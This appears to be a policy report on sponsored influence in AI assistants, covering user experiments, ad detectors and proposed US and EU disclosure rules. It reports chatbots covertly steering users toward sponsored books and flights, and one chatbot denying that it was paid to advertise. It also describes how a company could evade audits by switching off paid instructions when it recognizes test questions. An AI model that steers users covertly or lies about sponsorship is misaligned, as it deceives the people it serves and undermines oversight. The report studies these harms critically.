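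Of the 6,499 ads the researchers found, returned by 226 servers, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label. About 42% had none of the five things they looked for: a label, the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship, and separation from unpaid results. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard field that marks each paid item, so the agent's app can show a notice regardless of what the model writes.

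Labels can also affect AI shopping agents. In an earlier experiment, a "sponsored" tag made them less likely to choose a product. Pouryousef and colleagues cite later work by Wadi and Ma in which this effect weakened when the system prompt said that the agent worked for a booking platform. An agent that treats sponsorship as a reason for caution when working for a shopper may treat the sponsor as a partner when working for the shop. In other tests, a product's position in a list and promotional wording also affected agents' choices, so an advertiser may be able to influence them without an identifiable ad.

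### Whether people notice ads inside answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that put product recommendations in its answers. It inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation and chose a relevant product from a list. For example, it might mention the app MyFitnessPal in a plan for diet and exercise. The researchers told 179 American participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads.

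In the four groups that saw ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant said the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". People rated GPT-4o as more helpful and credible with unlabeled ads than with no ads. Labeling the ads lowered trust and made people less inclined to follow the chatbot's suggestions. Each group had only about 30 people, so the sizes of these differences are rough estimates.

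The label was a "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of each answer that contained an ad. Only about half of the people who could have seen it noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. More of them asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to remove them. In slides on the FTC's website for *Ads That Talk Back*, the published version of the study, Tang quotes a participant who said the chatbot had answered no when asked whether it was being paid to advertise. A user who can't see a label might reasonably ask the same question, so a false answer could do more damage than a missing label.

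In a larger experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The software randomly marked one in five of the books it showed as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running one of five leading models. Each of the five conditions had roughly 400 participants.

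| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

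About 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. A chatbot that only put sponsored books first had little more effect than the search page, but telling it to promote them raised the share who chose one by 34 percentage points. Hiding the promotion made the chatbot less persuasive, but 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance.

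The chatbot's treatment of the other books may have mattered more than its praise for the sponsored ones. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached more warnings to the unsponsored books or described them more flatly. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the link could have another cause. But it suggests that a label on the sponsored book would disclose only part of the influence, because users still wouldn't know that the chatbot had made the other books sound unfairly dull.

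All five models promoted the books about equally well, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had been relatively reluctant to recommend the expensive flight. The results probably differ because Salvi and colleagues explicitly told the models to persuade people, and because the sponsored books, unlike the flight, did not cost twice as much as the alternatives. A model that protects users from an obvious loss may still steer them toward a sponsored option when the options look equally good.

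### What the label did and did not change

Warning people and labeling the books reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1 point, so they could have helped somewhat but did not remove most of the effect. This comparison is slightly weaker than the others because the researchers tested the labeled chatbot in February 2026 and the unlabeled one in January.

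Participants first said whether the system had been biased or had tried to steer them, and the researchers gave everyone who said no an accuracy score of zero. The low accuracy figures therefore don't show that two-thirds of people missed the labels. Some may have seen "Sponsored" beside a book and still thought the chatbot was giving honest advice. A bigger label would not necessarily help them connect the label with the advice.

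It is also unclear how much the steering harmed anyone. Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their book for $1, and about two-thirds did, at similar rates in all five conditions. After participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted them. The researchers see the similar rates as evidence that participants were really convinced. But the software had chosen the sponsored books at random from titles that matched the request, so a sponsored book was often as suitable as the others. The same persuasion could harm people much more if the products were expensive or harmful.

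Labels have a clearer effect on trust than on choices. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an advertising disclosure appeared on a product that the user had explicitly asked for. The disclosure lowered trust in the AI by making it seem less neutral, though Ji and colleagues don't give the size of the effect. If the product is a good match, such a disclosure could reduce trust in the company without helping the user choose better.

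Two related experiments used other kinds of warning. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above conversations with a chatbot that flattered its users. A banner that said the chatbot was an AI had no clear effect on people's opinion of it. Banners that described its flattery slightly lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) showed users which manipulative tactics an agent was using. These users rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among users who did not see the tactics. In both groups, using a manipulative agent reduced people's trust in AI generally. Explaining the tactics seems to lower trust in an agent more than naming a general problem does, but people who trust an agent less may still make the same choice.

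### Software that looks for ads

Software might find ads that people miss in an answer. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 44,727 answers from AI search products, including 13,996 into which other researchers had inserted ads using language models. Heineking and colleagues then imitated advertisers who change their style to avoid detection by making new ads, partly with newer models. These ads were either open or covert and appealed to either reason or emotion.

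Covert ads that gave rational reasons were the hardest to detect. The best detector, which marks the words that belong to an ad, still found 98.9% of such ads written by newer models. A much lighter detector found only 43.0% of them, compared with 91.4% of ads in the original style. The lighter detector's low rate matters because an ad blocker would ideally run on the user's own phone or computer, where a large detector may be too slow.

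Nearly a third of the answers in the original test contained ads. Ads may be rarer in practice, which would make false alarms a bigger problem. The best detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the answers without ads. If 100 of 10,000 answers contained ads, it would find about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 22 other answers. The lighter detector would wrongly flag more than 500 and miss over half of the covert ads.

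These results are for ads inserted into finished answers, so every ad had specific words to find. A detector has nothing to mark when a travel assistant leaves out Booking.com, and it would also miss a payment that led the model to describe competing books less enthusiastically. Paid advice to buy a treadmill can look just like unpaid advice, and a detector that recognizes promotional language still can't determine whether anyone paid for it.

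### From the laboratory to products and training

The flight experiment most closely resembles the situation of a travel company that runs its own assistant and earns more from some airlines than from others. Such a company could already use nearly the same system prompt. The experiment applies much less to ChatGPT, because OpenAI's promise of answer independence rules out this kind of instruction. It shows what could happen if a company broke such a promise, but it is not evidence that any company has.

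Commercial products also add web searches, stored memories and longer instructions to the bare models that researchers usually test. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit based on 117 real shopping questions, argues that researchers should test the interfaces consumers use instead of relying on programming interfaces. There is still little evidence from products. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, found two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand selection in consumer health chatbots, and neither showed systematic commercial steering.

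Prompt experiments are a poorer guide to influence through training. A model with a sponsor in its system prompt has the information it needs to disclose the sponsorship, even if it usually doesn't disclose it, but a model trained on paid articles may have no information about the payment. Telling that model to disregard instructions to favor sponsors would probably achieve little, because it would have no such instructions. Asking for the cheapest flight could still work, because the model would have the prices.

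The size of the effect may also differ, because a prompt acts on the model directly when it answers, whereas fine-tuning removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues had introduced in pretraining. None of these studies trained one copy of a model with a sponsor's text and another without it, then compared what people chose after talking to each.

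## Disclosure rules that could apply to AI models

In the sponsorship experiments, models often did not disclose the sponsor when nobody told them to. Lawmakers who want users to learn about payments would therefore have to make companies responsible for disclosure. No US federal or EU law expressly requires a developer to reveal that someone paid to influence its training data, but existing laws and bills contain many provisions that such a rule could use.

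Suppose an air fryer company makes four payments. It pays an AI developer $200,000 to fine-tune its model on 500 examples that recommend the fryer. It pays a publisher $20,000 to rank the fryer first in a review, and the publisher discloses this at the top of the page. It pays an agency $50,000 to spread 300 flattering pages across the web, none of which mentions the money. It also spends $30,000 on an advertising slot below the answers of the developer's assistant, which searches the web before it answers.

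### A label on the answer

The most familiar rule would require the company running an assistant to label any answer that someone has paid it to influence. The developer in the example can easily label the advertising slot. It knows about the fine-tuning deal but can't tell which recommendations the 500 examples caused, so it would have to put the same notice on every answer about air fryers. Nobody paid it for the review or the agency's pages, so the rule wouldn't require it to label answers they influenced.

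Utah already has a disclosure rule for advertising by mental health chatbots. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), in force since May 2025, allows these chatbots to advertise a product in a conversation only if they identify the ad and disclose any sponsorship or agreement to promote the product. The supplier may not use what people type to choose which products to advertise to them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

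A much broader bill, the AI Advertising Disclosure Act, is before Congress. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced it in late August 2026. The bill, H.R. 10146, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, 2026). Two consumer groups have endorsed it, according to his office's announcement, *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026). The announcement also cites what appears to be the flight-booking experiment.

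The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would apply to companies whose consumer AI tools have more than 50,000 monthly users. They would have to disclose when a commercial arrangement leads an answer to recommend a product, rank it or leave a brand out. They would also have to disclose when they generate an answer using a system prompt, retrieved source or fine-tuning data that a third party provided or funded under such an arrangement. Pretraining data is not on that list, but the bill's general language about influence could cover it if someone proved the connection.

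The disclosure would have to appear with or before the paid content, be visible without scrolling, and stay attached when the user exports the conversation. It would state the kind of relationship but would not have to name the payer. A company also could not instruct its assistant to deny a commercial relationship when a user asks about one.

As drafted, the bill could require a notice on nearly every answer. It defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money, data, preferential access or other consideration that influences an answer, whichever side pays. Read literally, the definition includes a newspaper that sells its archive to a developer and a contractor that sells ordinary fine-tuning examples. Every answer from a fine-tuned model depends to some degree on those examples, so every answer would need a notice. The FTC, which would have 180 days to write regulations, might narrow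 the requirement. Congress could also limit the definition to payments intended to influence answers.

The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the bill. Injured users could also sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could award up to three times as much for a knowing violation. If 10,000 injured users each received one unlabeled answer about the fryer, the developer, which earned $200,000 from the deal, could owe up to $10 million, or $30 million if it had acted knowingly.

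Since May 2022, the European Union (EU) has banned businesses from showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing ads and payments for a higher ranking of products. The ban is in point 11a of Annex I to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances. A regulator therefore does not have to prove that a hidden payment affected anyone's choice, whereas the FTC must show that it was likely to affect choices.

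An assistant that sold first place in its fryer recommendations would probably fall under point 11a. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology is used to present them. Whether a paragraph of advice counts as "search results" is less certain, and no court appears to have decided this. Point 11a concerns only products, so it would not cover a government that paid for a more favorable description of a war.

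The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed in November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state and carries over the practices in Annex I. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect several countries, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

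It is unclear how much the proposed Digital Fairness Act would add for AI assistants. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) reports that the proposal also regulates AI shopping agents. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect consumers well when they use such agents.

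For ads in separate slots, Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act is more demanding than the US bill. An online platform must mark each ad in real time and say on whose behalf it appears, who paid if that is someone else, and the main reasons this user is seeing it. If an agency bought the slot for the fryer maker, users could find out who both companies were. But the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information its users provide and spreads it to the public, and an assistant that writes private answers does not fit that definition well.

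A company can evade a labeling rule by wording the notice vaguely or repeating it until people ignore it. Even a prominent label may have little effect, since few readers recognized labeled articles as ads.

### Disclosures carried over from sources

The publisher in the example disclosed the fryer maker's payment, but the assistant will probably drop that disclosure when it summarizes the review. A second rule would require the assistant's company to repeat a disclosure whenever an answer relies on the page that contains it.

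Some laws already require platforms to pass on labels that other people attach to content. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must let users declare that a post is commercial and must show that declaration to everyone who sees the post. From January 2027, California's AB 853 will require large platforms to show users the origin data embedded in pictures and other files, and will prohibit them from knowingly removing it. Both laws concern content that a platform passes on whole. An AI assistant takes a few facts from a page and rewrites them, so lawmakers would have to decide how much an answer must rely on a page before the assistant has to pass on that page's labels.

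The US bill might already contain such a duty. The fryer review is a retrieved source that a third party funded, and the maker's payment to the publisher is an exchange of money that influences the answer. But the bill separately defines "sponsored content" as the result of an arrangement with the assistant's own company, which suggests that its drafters had payments to that company in mind.

This is the easiest of the six rules to check from outside. A regulator could publish 200 test pages with known disclosures, ask questions that only those pages answer, and count how many disclosures reach the user. For the company, the hardest part would be finding disclosures that publishers word in hundreds of different ways. Publishers could make this easier by marking paid passages with a standard tag, like the "sponsored" tag Google introduced for paid links in 2019.

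A publisher could evade the rule by putting its disclosure in an image or serving the assistant a version of the page without it. The agency doesn't need to do this, because its pages never had a disclosure. If assistants add a warning only to reviews that disclose a payment, users may put more trust in reviews that hide one, and honest publishers will have a reason to stop disclosing.

### Reports along the supply chain

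US radio law requires everyone from the record company to the program supplier to pass on information about payments until it reaches the station. An AI version would require contractors that write fine-tuning examples to tell the developer about any sponsor. Publishers that license their archives would have to identify the paid articles in them.

In the example, the developer took the fryer maker's money itself, so it needs no report about the fine-tuning, but another company that builds a shopping assistant on the same model does. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give such companies technical documentation, including information on the type and origin of the training data. Adding a question about who paid to have data included would add little paperwork. Developers that train a smaller model on this model's answers would need the same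 information, since planted promotion can pass from one model to the next.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also require influencers to label each paid communication as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and would require the brands that hire them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that they do so. The proposal defines influencers by their popularity with an audience, which excludes an agency whose pages have almost no human readers. If lawmakers extended the brand's duty to text written for AI systems, the fryer maker would have to ensure that its agency's 300 pages disclosed the payment.

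Reporting's main advantage is that it creates two records of the same payment. A regulator can compare what the fryer maker says it spent with what the publisher says it received, so both would have to lie to hide the deal. Compliance mostly requires contract terms and record keeping. A brand can still evade the rule by hiring a middleman and asking no questions, as record companies did with independent promoters. The agency also has no contract with the developer, so its pages can enter the training data without anyone to send a report. If reports go only to the developer, users don't learn about the payments from them.

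### A public register of paid training data

A developer could also publish a list of the payments behind its training data. Two laws already require public summaries of training data, but both were designed mainly to address copyright and general transparency.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

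The Commission's template for these summaries covers the public datasets, licensed and other private data, web pages, user data and AI-generated data used in pretraining and fine-tuning. Developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they copied from, by amount of content. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers report the amount of text in wide ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

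California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including for fine-tuning. The summary must identify the datasets' sources or owners and state whether the datasets contain copyrighted material and whether the developer purchased or licensed them. The law sets no specific penalty.

Neither law requires developers to disclose whether a supplier paid to have its data included. California requires developers to say whether they purchased data, but a developer that was paid $200,000 to use the fryer examples could truthfully say that it had not purchased them. It might list the fryer maker as a source, but readers would assume that the company had supplied the data without paying. The European summary might cover the examples only in a general description of private data. It would also omit the agency's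 pages, unless they were on some of the largest domains the developer copied. Neither summary would cover retrieved pages, because the model processes them after training.

Lawmakers could fill this gap with a short additional entry. For the fryer deal, it would list the maker's name, the product, the stage of training, the number of examples and the model versions trained on them. It would also list any discount or other benefit a supplier gave in return for being included, since a publisher can pay for influence by accepting a lower licensing fee.

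The US bill would require a registry of commercial arrangements, updated in real time, but would keep it inside the company. Users could only ask whether an arrangement had affected the answers they received. A public registry would be more useful to reporters and competitors, who could look for patterns that no single user would notice. One model is the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a searchable public archive of their ads, including who paid, for a year after each ad last appeared.

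A register also avoids the hardest technical problem with labels, which is tracing a model's output back to its training data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as "still largely unsolved" and notes that linking a particular answer to a source requires knowing which datasets went into the model. A developer can record the fryer deal without knowing which answers it affected.

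The register would be difficult to check, because a regulator would need the developer's contracts and data records to find a missing entry. Honest developers could comply easily, since they already know who pays them. A dishonest developer could describe the payment as a research partnership, or have the sponsor overpay for advertising and supply the training examples for free.

### A ban on payment that alters answers

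A ban would prohibit the developer from accepting the $200,000. The advertising slot would remain legal as long as it had no effect on the answers. OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence what ChatGPT tells users, and a ban would make this a legal duty for every company.

Under EU law since 2018, investment advisers who call themselves independent cannot keep commissions from the companies whose products they recommend. Other advisers may accept some commissions under stricter conditions. A similar rule could let an AI company sell influence over its assistant's recommendations or call them independent, but not both.

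No current US or EU proposal appears to ban payment that alters an assistant's answers to adults. Bills about children come closer, but they concern advertising in general. The CHATBOT Act, which four senators introduced in April 2026, would prohibit targeted advertising to children, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*. It was not law when eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* described it. One version of a California bill, SB 1119, would have required companies to prevent chatbots from advertising products to children during conversations, according to an analysis by the state legislature.

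The AI Act already prohibits AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when these distort people's decisions in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might apply to a system that steers a person in financial trouble toward a payday loan, but it almost certainly would not apply to one that steers a shopper toward a slightly worse air fryer.

A regulator could enforce a ban on paid influence by checking contracts and accounts and by taking complaints from employees. Developers would lose revenue that might have kept prices down. A broad ban could also keep out useful information. For example, if a model gives a dangerously wrong cooking time for a fryer, the fryer's maker may be willing to pay to have it corrected. An exception for accurate data that a supplier provides free, similar to the one for free records given to radio stations,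 would solve much of this problem. However, companies could then get around the ban by supplying large amounts of accurate but one-sided material.

### Audits with and without the paid material

An independent auditor would measure what the fryer maker received for its money by comparing the model's answers before and after the 500 examples. The auditor would also compare answers with and without the review and the agency's pages in the model's search results.

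Suppose the examples raise the share of fryer answers that name the product from 20% to 32%. An auditor would need about 210 independent answers from each version of the model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% level. If the examples also raise mentions of the fryer in general cooking answers from 1.0% to 1.2%, detecting that change would take about 43,000 answers from each version. Auditing the obvious questions therefore takes relatively few answers, but looking for effects everywhere takes far more. If the agency's pages also entered the pretraining data, measuring their effect directly would require a second pretraining run.

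Existing law gives regulators some of the necessary access. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and search engines and lets approved researchers request their data. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself. Neither law requires a company to compare a model's answers with and without paid material. Senator Markey sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it had tested ChatGPT's recommendations for manipulation and how it would monitor whether its disclosures worked, but the letter does not oblige OpenAI to run such tests.

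An auditor also needs to know what to remove. An audit can show that the model names the fryer more often than it used to, but not whether anyone paid for the change, so it works best alongside supply-chain reports or a register. Even then, the auditor could miss something important because, as Qiu and Mei point out, most measures of answer quality detect false statements but not omissions. For example, an answer that leaves out a cheaper fryer may contain no errors.

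A company could cheat by recognizing the auditor's questions and turning off a paid instruction while its model answers them. Using a random sample of real users' questions, with personal details removed, would make this harder.

### The four payments under each rule

The table applies each rule to the fryer maker's payments, assuming that companies comply.

| Rule | Fine-tuning examples | Paid review | Agency's web pages | Advertising slot |
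|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the answer | Revealed by a general notice | Not revealed | Not revealed | Revealed |
| Passing on disclosures | Not revealed | Revealed if the answer relies on the review | Not revealed, because the pages contain no disclosure | Not covered |
| Supply-chain reports | Revealed to companies that build on the model | Revealed to the developer if it licenses the review | Not revealed | Not covered |
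| Public register | Revealed | Revealed only if the developer trains on a licensed copy | Not revealed | Not covered |
| Ban | Prohibited | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed |
| Audit | Effect measured | Effect measured if the auditor knows about the review | Effect of retrieved pages measured if the auditor knows about them | Effect on the answer measured |

None of the rules by itself would reveal the payment to the agency. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, the maker and the agency should already disclose it on the pages. If they did, the disclosure would also appear in the assistant's answer under the second rule. Stricter enforcement against companies that commission hidden advertising would therefore do more about these pages than imposing another duty on the developer.

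### A duty of loyalty

Pachal argues that disclosure matters less than whether an assistant is loyal to its user. Pachal cites a survey by the marketing company impact.com, which found that 24% of shoppers who use AI do so to avoid sponsored results and ads. Those shoppers presumably want the assistant to resist sponsors' influence for them, and a list of sponsors would leave them to do much of that themselves.

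US law already imposes a duty of loyalty on investment advisers, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. They must eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent, so a duty of loyalty can still require disclosure. A similar duty for AI assistants would forbid the developer from recommending the fryer because of the $200,000 when another product suits the user better.

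A duty of loyalty would also cover cases that a payment rule misses. A developer that sold its own air fryer could not favor it over a better one, even if nobody had paid the developer to do so. The developer would also have to take reasonable care when weighing its sources, such as by giving less credit to a review whose publisher sold first place. It could not excuse a bad recommendation just because the agency had paid someone else.

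DSA Observatory (2026) proposes a related change to EU consumer law, which would update the standard of professional diligence so that a business would breach it by exploiting consumers' digital vulnerability or its own digital advantage over them. This would be a general duty of fair dealing, somewhat weaker than an adviser's duty to put the client first.

Disloyalty would be hard to prove because several air fryers may suit the same user, so a company could defend almost any recommendation as reasonable. An instruction to put customers first would not prove loyalty either, since some models given one still favored sponsored flights. One solution would be to shift the burden of proof. A company that had accepted money from the maker of a recommended product would have to show, with a comparison test, that its answers had not changed.

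### Objections and replies

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to compel companies to speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A disclosure such as "The maker of this air fryer paid for this advertisement" should easily meet that test. "This answer may be biased" is less clearly factual, especially if the developer doesn't know whether the payment had any effect. A rule that required companies to disclose only who paid whom, and for what, would be easier to defend.

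Political payments are harder to regulate because courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making news organizations publish details about the political ads on their websites. A disclosure rule covering governments that pay for favorable answers could face a similar challenge. Courts would be more likely to uphold the rule if it made the company that took the money disclose the payment, without requiring it to comment on the views expressed. They would probably scrutinize a ban more closely than a labeling requirement, since a ban restricts what a company may say for money.

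**Trade secrets.** Developers regard the makeup of their training data as valuable. Elon Musk's xAI sued over California's AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would expose its trade secrets and violate the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law during the case. A register of payments would reveal much less than a description of the whole dataset. Rivals would learn that an air fryer maker had paid for 500 examples, which would not help them train a better model. If the exact number were sensitive, the developer could give a range, though it would have to be much narrower than those in the European template.

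**Small developers.** Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states in 2026 and describes the resulting rules as increasingly fragmented. The US bill would add to this fragmentation because it would leave stricter state laws in place. A small company that takes no money for influence could easily comply with a register, since its entry would be a single line saying so. Passing on disclosures and running audits would cost it much more. Lawmakers could require those only of companies that run large assistants or sell influence. The bill's threshold of 50,000 monthly users is an imprecise measure of company size, because a three-person start-up could exceed it within weeks.

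**Payments the developer cannot know about.** It would be unfair to punish the developer for failing to disclose the agency's $50,000 when it had no way of knowing about the payment. The US bill contains no explicit exception for such cases. Radio law requires stations to use reasonable diligence, and a rule for AI could do the same. The developer would have to ask its suppliers about payments, read the disclosures on pages it retrieves and act on credible reports of hidden campaigns. If those checks missed the payment, the fryer maker and the agency, who know about it, would be liable. This would leave a gap when the payer is abroad or no longer exists.

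**Some influence is too diffuse to label.** The fine-tuning examples raised mentions of the fryer by 12 percentage points in fryer answers and 0.2 points in general cooking answers. If the assistant gives 1 million fryer answers and 50 million cooking answers a month, the maker gains 120,000 mentions in fryer answers and 100,000 in cooking answers. A notice on every fryer answer seems reasonable, but one on every cooking answer would appear 500 times for each additional mention, and people would soon stop reading it.

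The objection is therefore right about labels for much of the influence, but it does not apply to the other rules in the same way. The developer could list the deal in a register, report the measured effect on both kinds of question and label only the fryer answers. When the influence involves no product name, such as general advice to buy equipment, even the measurement is uncertain. Qiu and Mei note that auditors would first need a neutral baseline, and that a model's ordinary biases can look just like commercial framing. A regulator could still learn from the contract that someone had paid for the framing, without deciding what a neutral answer would have been.
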